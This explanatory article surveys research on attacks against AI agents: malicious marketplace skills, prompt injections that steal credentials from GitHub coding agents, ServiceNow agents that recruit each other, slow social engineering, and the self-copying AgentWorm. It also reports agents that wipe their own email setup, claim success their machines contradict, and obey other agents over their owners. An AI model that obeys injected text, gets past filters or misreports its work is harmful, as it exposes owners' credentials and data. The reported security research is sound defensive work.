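People, or simple scripts, may have been behind much of this material. Li tried to distinguish them from agents by the timing of their posts. An OpenClaw agent checks the forum on a schedule, so its posts should come at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent by hand at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean (CV = σ/μ). An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CV of 0. Li treated a CV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a CV above 1 as a sign of human influence.

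Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including the agents' religion and their manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

This method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent that checks the forum on schedule may not post every time. If it posts at each check independently with probability p, the gaps between posts, measured in checks, have a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so CV = √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, the agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that posted at one check in ten would score about 0.95 without any human involvement, and chance alone would push some such agents above 1. The median account scored 1.08, which is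 close to what purely random timing produces.

Li's best supporting evidence comes from the shutdown that followed the database breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Irregular accounts therefore tended to have attentive owners, though those owners did not necessarily write the posts. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's profile on X, showed no relation to timing.

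The evidence is firmer that a few operators produced much of the content. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, including one text that appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity also peaked during North American and European business hours, although agents can run at any hour.

Brach and colleagues go further and call Moltbook "more of a harmless slopocalypse", slop being a common word for low-quality AI text. Their reason mostly concerns training data rather than attacks on agents. To see what would happen if future models learned from Moltbook, they trained an existing model further on its posts. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same number of Reddit posts reduced it to 21.4%, so text from agents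 was not much worse as training material than text from people. The experiment did not test what happens when an agent with access to its owner's email reads the posts, and the team lists leaked credentials among the remaining risks.

10a Labs replies to the sceptics that a malicious instruction is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, because agents "are designed to be trusting". *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, by the security company Zenity Labs, likewise reports that attacks on Moltbook seemed crafted to target other agents, whether a person or an agent had devised them. This is a good answer to doubts about who wrote the posts, but if many accounts belong to scripts that post and never read, a malicious post has far fewer potential victims than the forum's membership suggests.

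### How a malicious skill works

OpenClaw agents use Moltbook through a skill. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that this skill tells agents to fetch its instructions again from Moltbook's server at each check-in, so the site's operator can change them at any time. Owners have at least chosen to join Moltbook, but ClawHub offered thousands of skills from strangers. In early February, anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill there, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

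In *ClawHavoc* (2026), the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Each had a professional-looking description and an ordinary purpose, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Some had names like "clawhub" with a doubled letter or extra characters at the end, to catch people who mistyped.

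The malicious instructions were in a section headed "Prerequisites", where the attacker claimed that the skill needed a helper program. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't open to inspect. Mac users were told to copy a command from a web page and run it. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server, and the script downloaded and started Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, the keys used to log in to servers, and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

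This trick doesn't depend on a language model and would also work with a browser extension. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found mostly conventional malware packaged as skills, from a few large campaigns. The packaging still helps the attacker, because agents legitimately read files, log in to services and run commands, so a skill can describe theft as part of the job. For instance, it can present reading a password as setting up a login, or collecting private files as synchronising context.

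Other skills relied more on the agent. A fake weather tool in Koi's audit read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address. Two skills for a betting site worked as advertised, but a line hidden in their working code gave the attacker live control of the machine whenever the agent ran a search. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, after one use, fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the owner never used the skill again.

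A skill can also attack through plain-language instructions alone, which a conventional code scanner isn't built to detect (*ASTELD*, 2026). Such instructions are enough because a skill has all the agent's privileges. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that these privileges include acting through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

### Malicious, suspicious or careless

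In its first audit, Koi classified 12% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious. By 16 February its count had risen to 824, but the share had fallen to just under 8% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding in the first audit, and the skills' near-identical text must have made most of them easy to recognise. Koi used the audit to promote its own scanner, but it also published the full list of skill names for others to check.

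Other figures for the same marketplace are higher:

- Unit 42 cites the security company Bitdefender for about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) gives "over 800" malicious skills and roughly 20%.
- *SkillGate* (2026) also gives roughly 20%, but for 1,184 skills.
- *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, gives 36.8%.

Eight hundred skills are 20% of 4,000, and 1,184 are 20% of about 5,900. ClawHub must have passed through both sizes during its rapid growth in early February, so either percentage could have been right for a few days. Both are misleading as general descriptions of the marketplace, because the total was changing faster than the articles that cited it. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the 1,184 came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, so the share of malicious skills is a poor measure of how many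 publishers were dishonest.

The 36.8% figure appears to be the share of skills that a scanner flagged, not the share that are malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) compared automatic scanners on ClawHub and found that they flagged between 16.7% and 41.9% of skills, depending on the scanner. A skill that reads a password to log in to its owner's email can look much like one that steals the password.

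Manual review reduces the number of skills counted as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of seven marketplaces with a tool the researchers built for the purpose, which flagged 620 skills. Two researchers independently examined each one and confirmed 400 as malicious, so more than a third of the flags were false. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were previously unknown and came from three marketplaces that already claimed to screen what they published. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan of an older copy of ClawHub's catalogue, in which researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. They counted republished copies separately, but ran out of time to review every flagged skill.

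Scanners also miss many malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench*'s tests, a scanner from the security company Snyk raised only 82 false alarms but missed 2,814 malicious skills, more than 70% of those in the test. A count that starts from a scanner's output can therefore be too low even after people remove the false alarms.

Skills can also expose credentials without being malicious. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) reports at second hand that Snyk audited 3,984 skills and found 283, or 7.1%, that exposed API keys, tokens or passwords in the context window through poor design. Once a key is there, an attacker can ask for it through a later prompt injection. If both this figure and Koi's second count are right, these careless skills were about as common on ClawHub as malicious ones.

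The best-supported estimate is that 8% to 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious in the first half of February. This estimate doesn't apply to other marketplaces, or to ClawHub after it removed the skills Koi reported and began screening new ones.

### From exposure to obedience

A malicious post does harm only if an agent reads it and acts on it. 10a Labs states that it documented exposure and did not try to measure compromise. Most of the posts may have reached few agents, if any. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes a forum where some posts stayed at the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days. In the busiest community, though, spam pushed an ordinary new post out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. An agent that checks once every half-hour has roughly a 1-in-30 chance of seeing a post that is visible for one minute. A burst of 5,000 posts doesn't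 reach 5,000 times as many agents as a single post, because each agent that checks during the burst still fetches only about 15 of them.

Two of the studies looked for signs of obedience in the replies. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 4.9% of responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5% as defensive, while 17% treated the attack as a philosophical question. Manik and Wang found that warnings were more common under posts with action-inducing language. But replies don't establish whether an agent obeyed, because it can claim to have done something it hasn't or obey without replying. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out the instructions.

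Zenity Labs measured how agents acted on posts. Its researchers first copied Moltbook's list of new posts to their own server, added test posts and watched how their own agents, running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, reacted. The agents largely ignored crude prompt injections and skipped or downvoted spam. They responded much better to stories that ended with an open question, such as one about a supposed audit of the agents' network. The researchers then used several accounts to publish similar posts on the real forum, with a link in each post to a harmless page they controlled. They also had their accounts upvote the posts to give them some initial credibility.

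In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. This is the best evidence from the live forum that strangers' posts can make agents act. The success rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. The number of addresses is also not the number of agents, and people or search engines' crawlers may have followed some of the links. Zenity Labs concludes that it saw "hundreds" of active agents, far fewer than the tens of thousands of popular accounts.

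The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* overstates the researchers' test by describing it in the headline as hijacking the forum, when the agents had opened a link. Agents routinely fetch pages, but the model might refuse to run a command from one, or the harness might block it. Opening the link still brings a page of the attacker's choosing into the context window, and that page isn't subject to the forum's limits on what an account may post.

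Researchers need a population they control to measure how often an attack succeeds. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) uses a private copy of Moltbook, where five OpenClaw agents with different personas read manipulated posts. The researchers count how often an agent acts on the false information. They then give the agent a related task in a new session to test whether the information is still in its memory and affects what it does.

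The number of people who installed the malicious skills is unknown. Koi doesn't estimate the number of victims, and ClawHub's download counts are unreliable because, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the attackers inflated them. A malicious skill would probably often succeed once installed, since *SkillGate* cites experiments by Schmotz and colleagues in which coding agents were broadly susceptible to malicious skill files. But the attacks that used fake prerequisites also required someone to install the helper program, and an audit of the marketplace can't show how many owners, or agents acting for them, did so.

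## Researchers' attacks on agents in real products

Audits of posts and skills don't show what an agent does after it reads a malicious instruction. Researchers can test this by planting instructions in a product that companies already use and then acting as the customer. Zenity did this before its lab tested agents on Moltbook. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, it demonstrated a group of attacks called AgentFlayer on ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Einstein and other products, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*.

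Einstein helps sales staff with customer records. Zenity's researchers planted hidden instructions in those records through the contact form on a company's website. When a salesperson asked Einstein for the latest cases, it read the instructions and changed every customer's email address to one at a domain the researchers controlled, so later messages would have gone through that domain. Salesforce fixed this flaw on 11 July 2025, before the talk. Zenity says limits on web addresses in Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT also stopped some attacks, but that companies often relax such limits under competitive pressure.

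### Coding agents that read strangers' text

Researchers later attacked agents that hold more valuable credentials. Many of these agents work on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code. On a public project, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a problem or a pull request to propose a change to the code. Some projects have an AI agent read these submissions first. The agent runs on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job automatically when a submission arrives. It needs credentials to do the job, so it has access to the project's credentials while it reads text written by strangers.

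In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published Comment and Control, an attack on three such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the common pattern, in which the agent reads instructions in a title or comment, runs commands that collect credentials, and publishes the result on GitHub, where the attacker can pick it up without needing a server.

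| Agent | Where the instructions were | Who had to act | Bounty | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | title of a pull request | nobody | $100 | blocked one command, updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | title of an issue and comments under it | nobody | $1,337 | added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | invisible comment in an issue | a maintainer, by assigning the issue to Copilot | $500 | said it was exploring further restrictions |

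ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes how Anthropic's agent, which looks for security problems in proposed changes, posted the project's stolen credentials as one of its findings. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which few maintainers read.

Copilot was the hardest target because GitHub had added three protections in code, but Guan got past all of them. A filter kept credentials out of the process that ran the agent's commands, but other programs on the same machine still held them where those commands could read them. A scanner checked the agent's work for strings that looked like credentials, but did not recognise them in encoded form. A firewall blocked most of the internet, but it had to let the agent reach GitHub, where the attacker could collect the credentials. GitHub first closed Guan's report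 because its staff could not reproduce the attack. It reopened the report after he showed, from Copilot's own code, that the filter was meant to prevent this kind of attack.

The number of projects open to the attack is unknown. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from pull requests that outsiders submit from their own copies of the code. Guan responds that some projects override this default, but does not say how many. The default also does not cover issues, through which the instructions reached the Google and GitHub agents.

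The repairs were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, yet told Guan that the tool, which reads proposed changes, was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan argues that other commands would achieve the same result as the blocked one, though SecurityWeek reports that he did not attempt a full attack after the fix. Google added warnings but left the agent's tools unchanged.

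### Safe steps that add up to a leak

In July 2026 Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, disclosed related flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He attacked each agent in its maker's own GitHub repository, in the default configuration, so the companies could not attribute the flaws to customer error.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a simple version of the attack. An outsider submits a tidy bug report containing commands. The agent asks to run them, and the harness approves because they look safe. The agent then posts the output in the public discussion, because it posts its answers there by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone", Meged told the site, but together they make whatever the commands found public.

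Meged concludes that the flaws were in the harness and that prompt injection only delivered these attacks. OpenAI's workflow, for example, ran Codex twice in one shared folder, the second time with more privileges. During the first run, Meged's injected text made it write instructions into a workspace file, and the second run loaded that file as trusted.

Google's case supports him more strongly. The flaws in Gemini CLI have the maximum severity score of 10 in OSV's public vulnerability database (*GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026). Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that when the tool ran unattended, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. A malicious settings file in that folder could run commands before the sandbox started, according to PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD*. As described, this attack did not require the model to follow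 any instructions. Google had also repeated GitHub's mistake with Copilot by letting commands with a cleaned environment read secrets from the program that had started them.

Meged's argument is less complete for Claude Code and Codex, because a model that ignored the stranger's text would have stopped the attack at its first step. Since training can't guarantee that a model will ignore such text, the argument is most useful as advice about where to make repairs.

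Anthropic's repairs show how hard that can be when they come one at a time. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, lists three successive flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each of which Meged found after Anthropic had patched the one before:

- The harness put each command through 23 checks. One option passed them as harmless text, but the program that received it treated it as the name of another program to run.
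- After Anthropic took away the agent's command line, Meged got secrets out through reading operations that the harness approved automatically.
- He then used public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A harness may reasonably class a download as reading, but each download also changes a number that anyone can see. A pattern of downloads can presumably carry a secret to whoever is watching the numbers.

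Meged told Help Net Security that every patch closed the specific hole, but that he also learned from it where to look next. His complaint is that Anthropic paid a bounty for each bug, which encouraged everyone to treat the bugs as separate when they came from one design. His three rounds show that the patches pushed the leak into places where an owner was less likely to notice it, though they can't prove that a fourth round would have succeeded. Novee has a commercial interest in the subject because it uses AI agents for automated penetration testing (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems), but all three companies changed their products or workflows in response.

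Google and OpenAI changed more of the design. Google stopped trusting folders automatically in unattended runs, even though this could break customers' existing workflows, and OpenAI split its two runs into isolated jobs. Witts reports that the companies have patched all the vulnerabilities, though the Codex fix mostly applies to OpenAI's own repository. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, notes that OpenAI documented the instruction file as an untrusted input and that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

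The details in accounts of Meged's research support credential theft for Claude Code and Gemini CLI. For Codex, they describe a hijacked second run, which is serious but is not credential theft. Some summaries still say Meged stole secrets from all three companies' repositories.

### Agents that recruit other agents

In each of these attacks on coding tools, the compromised agent already had the access the attacker wanted. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed in 2025 that an agent without that access can find another agent that has it. He tested Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow, a cloud service that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work.

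Now Assist agents can call on one another when one can't finish a task. AppOmni found that three default settings made this possible: the standard models supported it, the system grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable by the others. Customers often did not realise that their agents formed a team.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He then logged in as an ordinary user who could create tickets but could not see anyone else's. He created a ticket whose description asked any agent that read it to copy in the text of a ticket he was not allowed to open, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it used the second to copy the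 text into Costello's ticket. Costello then opened his ticket as the ordinary user and read the confidential text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Its access rules would have stopped the ordinary user, but Now Assist agents normally act with the privileges of the person who starts the task, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to email data out of the company.

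ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended. It clarified its documentation and, as AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports, emailed customers about the risk, but it left the feature on by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". He thinks the only real fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions. Since that would defeat much of the purpose of automation, he thinks customers should at least have to switch the feature on themselves.

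ServiceNow had quickly patched another of AppOmni's findings, a flaw called BodySnatcher that let an outsider impersonate an account holder by knowing their email address. The company understandably treated the two findings differently, because no customer wants impersonation to be possible, but many want agents that divide up work. Costello still has the stronger argument about defaults, because an administrator can't accept a risk on her company's behalf if she doesn't know that her agents can recruit each other.

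AppOmni writes that the attack succeeds only when the agents' tools run without a person's approval, and Costello chose which agents to deploy together. On 19 November, the same month the finding made the news, AppOmni (2025) also announced a product to block such attacks. However, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the finding does not depend on AppOmni's word. Laboratory experiments are better suited to testing how readily agents in general accept requests from one another.

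### Persuasion over several messages

An attacker who can converse with an agent can spread an attack over several messages instead of fitting it into one planted text. Kirk and Daly (2026) tried this on OpenClaw agents in *Phishing the agent*, a study for Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses.

In their most detailed test, an attacker has taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, has full access to the owner's Mac, including its password store. The attacker asks for an access token but tells the agent not to send it over Telegram because that would be unsafe. The agent agrees that this is a good instinct and displays the token in a window on the Mac. The attacker then resets the agent, which clears the conversation, and asks for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent's context window now contains nothing about the token on the screen,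 so the agent takes the screenshot and sends it to Telegram.

As in Novee's attacks, each step looked acceptable, but the combination caused the leak. Kirk and Daly found that Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, especially repeated ones, and stayed cautious for the rest of the chat. That caution was in the context window, so an attacker who cleared the window with a reset could remove the caution too. Kirk said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that tricking an agent has to be "long and slow", which he counted as good news for defenders.

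The other results were uneven. One agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account and immediately warned that its owner should cancel it. Another at first refused to explain how the software stored a session token, but did so when told that the answer was public. The largest leak happened without any attack. Okta's team asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and the agent put its entire store of passwords and keys in the email address field. That agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model that its developers built without the usual restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about agents on mainstream models. Kirk and Daly don't report how many times they ran each test. Their Telegram scenario also gives the attacker the owner's authority from the start, much as an open control panel would.

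In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) mostly tested what people without that authority could do. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines for two weeks. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, a private Discord server for each group and unrestricted command-line access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents and tried to break them. The study describes 11 cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attack failed.

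One researcher used social engineering to get emails from an agent's mailbox. He rejected the agent's suggestions for solving an invented problem, accused it of a breach of privacy until it apologised, and told it that time was running out. He then asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. The agent supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

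Another agent managed a fictional owner's mailbox, where the team had planted a Social Security number and bank details. The agent refused when a stranger asked for the Social Security number. When the stranger asked for the emails themselves, the agent returned them without checking what they contained, and the number was included.

In a third case, an agent did damage but leaked little. A researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after she pressed it and confirmed twice, it wiped its own email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. In several other cases, agents also reported success when the state of the machine contradicted their reports. An owner who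 relies on the agent's evening summary to spot an attack could therefore miss it.

Five attacks failed. Agents did not follow malicious instructions that a researcher broadcast to them, and they refused to help forge emails. One agent refused to edit data directly in a file when it was supposed to use only the proper interface. Another attempt at manipulation also failed. When a researcher asked to browse the agents' configuration files, the agents warned each other about the suspicious request and refused it. Contact between agents helped them resist this attack, although it had spread unsafe habits in one of the 11 cases.

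Shapira and colleagues chose the eleven failures and five successes as representative cases and state that they did not set out to estimate rates, so their counts do not give a failure rate. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, people prompted most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for instructions even when told to act alone. The study is good evidence about how agents treat people who write to them, but much weaker evidence about what a large population of agents does unattended.

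### How much one success proves

As Shapira and colleagues point out, a single counterexample proves that a weakness exists. We can learn very little from it about how often the attack works. If a researcher tries an attack once and it succeeds, she can rule out only true success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If she tried many times and published the attempt that worked, readers can rule out even less.

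Some attacks would be dangerous even with a low success rate, because attackers can easily repeat them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 5%, 50 attempts give a 92% chance. Anyone can open an issue on each of 50 GitHub projects for free. The ServiceNow attack is harder to repeat because it needs an account inside the target company and a privileged user who sets the agents to work on the ticket. Okta's main scenario is also harder to repeat, since it begins with a stolen Telegram account.

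The demonstrations don't show whether criminals have used any of these paths. PointGuard AI, a security vendor, writes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of Novee's findings when they became public. That doesn't rule out smaller attacks, and Meged says his last route out of Claude Code left nothing in the logs.

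## Laboratory experiments: instructions that spread from agent to agent

Researchers measure how often an attack works by repeating it under the same conditions on agents they run themselves. In 2025 two teams used such experiments to test whether agents obey other agents more readily than they obey people or documents. Later teams let the instructions spread from the second agent to a third and beyond.

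### Requests from other agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov attacked teams of agents built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In a typical team, a coordinating agent divides the user's request among agents that read files, browse the web, and write and run code.

The attack starts when a user asks the team to look at a web page. In most versions, the page leads the team to download and open a file. The agent that opens it sees a fake error message with instructions to run the file as a program to make it readable. That agent passes the message to the coordinator, which mistakes it for a genuine progress report and tells another agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker control of the computer. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which an outsider tricks a program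 into using its legitimate authority for them.

The researchers ran each version of the attack 10 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. Averaged across models, the malicious code ran in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on how the team was organised. (A plain mean of the published figures for each model would be 49% to 77%, so the averages probably give some models more weight.) Three older forms of indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of runs. GPT-4o refused outright 72% of the time when a user asked for such code directly, and never ran it, but teams using GPT-4o ran the code in 58% to 90% of runs when the request came through the web page.

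A refusal by one agent did not always protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself and warned against running it, but a third agent ran it.

The comparison with older prompt injections probably exaggerates how much trust between agents matters, because the wording of the attacks also differed. The older attacks used templates from earlier research, while the new one used a believable error message, which might also have worked better on a single agent.

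Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of trust. They gave 18 models the same malicious commands in three ways. In the first, a user gave the command to the agent directly. In the second, the researchers hid the command in white text on a white background, in a document the agent consulted to answer an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had access to the command line, to run the command.

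Direct orders worked on 17 of the 18 models, poisoned documents on 15, and requests from another agent on all 18. The three models that resisted at least one attack were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

These figures make the models look more vulnerable than they are, because the researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware in even one of up to 18 tries. A model that obeyed only 5% of the time would fail a test of all 18 tries 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60). The success rates of the most effective prompt for each route are more informative. The best prompt delivered through a document worked 78% of the time, and the best one delivered through another agent, which was a different prompt, worked 100% of the time.

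Even that gap may have causes other than trust. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so its developers intended it to obey. It also received only the command, while the models in the other two tests saw the command surrounded by urgent demands to run it immediately, which may have made them suspicious.

Another of the study's tests supports this reading. For three of the models, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. Direct orders and poisoned documents still got malicious commands through this tool, but when the request came from another agent, all three models used only the address and ignored the rest. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that can also start programs, all three ran the attacker's command. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that agents treat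 having a tool as permission to use it. This explains their results at least as well as trust does.

In both experiments the agents belonged to one team and worked for one user. Agents in a public forum or a group chat have different owners and less reason to cooperate. In the two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues, some agents even warned each other about a suspicious request.

### The first self-copying prompts

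An instruction can spread on its own only if the agents that follow it also pass it on. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a piece of malicious text that spread this way in a simulated company email system. Each employee had an AI assistant that looked up earlier emails before drafting a message. When an assistant looked up an email containing the text, it followed the instructions and copied the text into its draft, along with confidential information. The recipient's assistant could later look up the new message and do the same.

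Matsuoka reports that the simulation used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Roughly one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, which he treats only as evidence that the attack is feasible. Triedman and colleagues report that the success rate depended on the model and on how the assistants looked up emails. Zhang and colleagues, of the AgentWorm team, class Morris II as a single-hop attack (a hop is the passing of an instruction from one agent to the next). They argue that it stops spreading once assistants no longer retrieve the poisoned email. They were keen to distinguish their own worm from Morris II, but the weakness is real, because the malicious text never became part of an assistant's settings.

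Later the same year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published Prompt Infection, an attack that spread through a team of agents instead of a mail system. Its self-copying text told the agents to steal data, write scams or produce malware. Triedman and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with GPT-4o. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, more capable models carried out the attack more effectively. Zha and Wang (2026) point out in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that neither Morris II nor Prompt Infection persisted after a session ended.

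Self-copying attacks remained rare. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 prompt-based attacks, classes three as worms. One of them, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. The malicious instruction also persisted between sessions because it was stored in the infected repository.

### How AgentWorm infects an agent

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentWorm, published in March 2026, to survive restarts. It works in three phases:

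1. The agent saves the instruction in the workspace file that holds its operating rules. One part goes into the list of things to do at start-up, and another becomes a standing rule for shared channels.
2. At the next restart, the harness loads the file and the agent carries out the start-up part. In the tests this meant collecting information about the machine, using up its processing power, or fetching new orders from a server.
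3. Whenever the agent writes in a shared channel, the standing rule makes it pass the whole instruction to the other agents there.

An infected agent can pass on the instruction by sharing a link to a web page that contains it, recommending a skill whose set-up steps add it to the file, or writing it out in a direct message. When it uses a direct message, the infected agent also asks the recipient to paste back the saved text, compares the two versions word by word and sends corrections.

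In one recorded run, an infected agent called Alice greeted a newcomer, Bob, and suggested some set-up steps. Bob took the message for a routine administrative request and edited its file 25 seconds later. Nobody had told Bob to drop its safety rules, but it had reasoned that the change was legitimate. When a third agent, Carol, said hello, Bob welcomed her with the same steps, less than two minutes after Alice's first message.

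The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one machine, each with its own files and settings. The copies were connected only by a relay that imitated a chat channel. The researchers tested every combination of five models, three routes and three payloads 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials, and reset everything before each trial. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

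A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked. The researchers first checked the target's workspace file for the instruction. They then restarted the agent and looked on the disk for traces of the payload. Finally, they sent the agent a harmless message in a new channel to see whether its reply contained the instruction. These checks are stronger evidence than agents' replies on Moltbook.

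### How often AgentWorm succeeded

All three phases worked in 63% of trials:

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes, first attempt | All routes, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 22% | 40% |
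| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 46% | 63% |

The choice of model made a large difference mainly for attacks through web pages and direct messages. GLM-5 resisted about 60% of the attacks by those two routes but accepted 90% of those that came through a skill. An agent installs a skill to follow its instructions, so a step that edits a file looks like ordinary set-up. However, the researchers had put the skill packages in place before the trials, so the 82% probably doesn't account for the chance that an agent or its owner would decline to install a stranger's skill.

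Retries raised the overall success rate from 46% to 63%, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhang and colleagues write that repeated conversation can wear down a model's safety training. But the extra attempts alone could explain the gain, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt on DeepSeek-V3.2 had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 90% of the time (1 − 0.46³), but the measured rate was 78%. Part of the shortfall arises because the infected agent retried only if the target had not saved the instruction, not if a later phase failed.

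The worm's success rate varied with its payload, although the team concludes that the payload made no difference. The rate was 69% when the payload collected information about the machine and 57% when it fetched orders from a server. For direct messages to GLM-5, the rates were 62% and 16%. Whether at least some models followed the instruction evidently depended on what it would do.

### Carriers without symptoms

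Most failures came in the first phase, when the agent never saved the instruction, which happened in 23% of trials. Kimi-K2.5 saved the instruction in 65% of its trials but carried out the payload in only 48%, because it often refused to run the suspicious command after the restart.

Kimi-K2.5 still passed the instruction on in 55% of its trials. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that spreads the instruction without carrying out the start-up action an "asymptomatic carrier". The start-up action and the rule for shared channels are separate entries in the file, so an agent can refuse the first and still obey the second. All three phases worked in 40% of the Kimi-K2.5 trials, so the remaining trials in which the instruction spread, about 15% of the total, must have produced a carrier. The owner of a carrier would see no damage and have little reason to look at the file.

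Because of carriers, the 63% figure also understates the worm's spread. Agents passed the instruction on in 73% of trials, averaged over the five models. The 73% figure is better for predicting how far the worm would travel, though the team's own forecast uses the success rates for all three phases.

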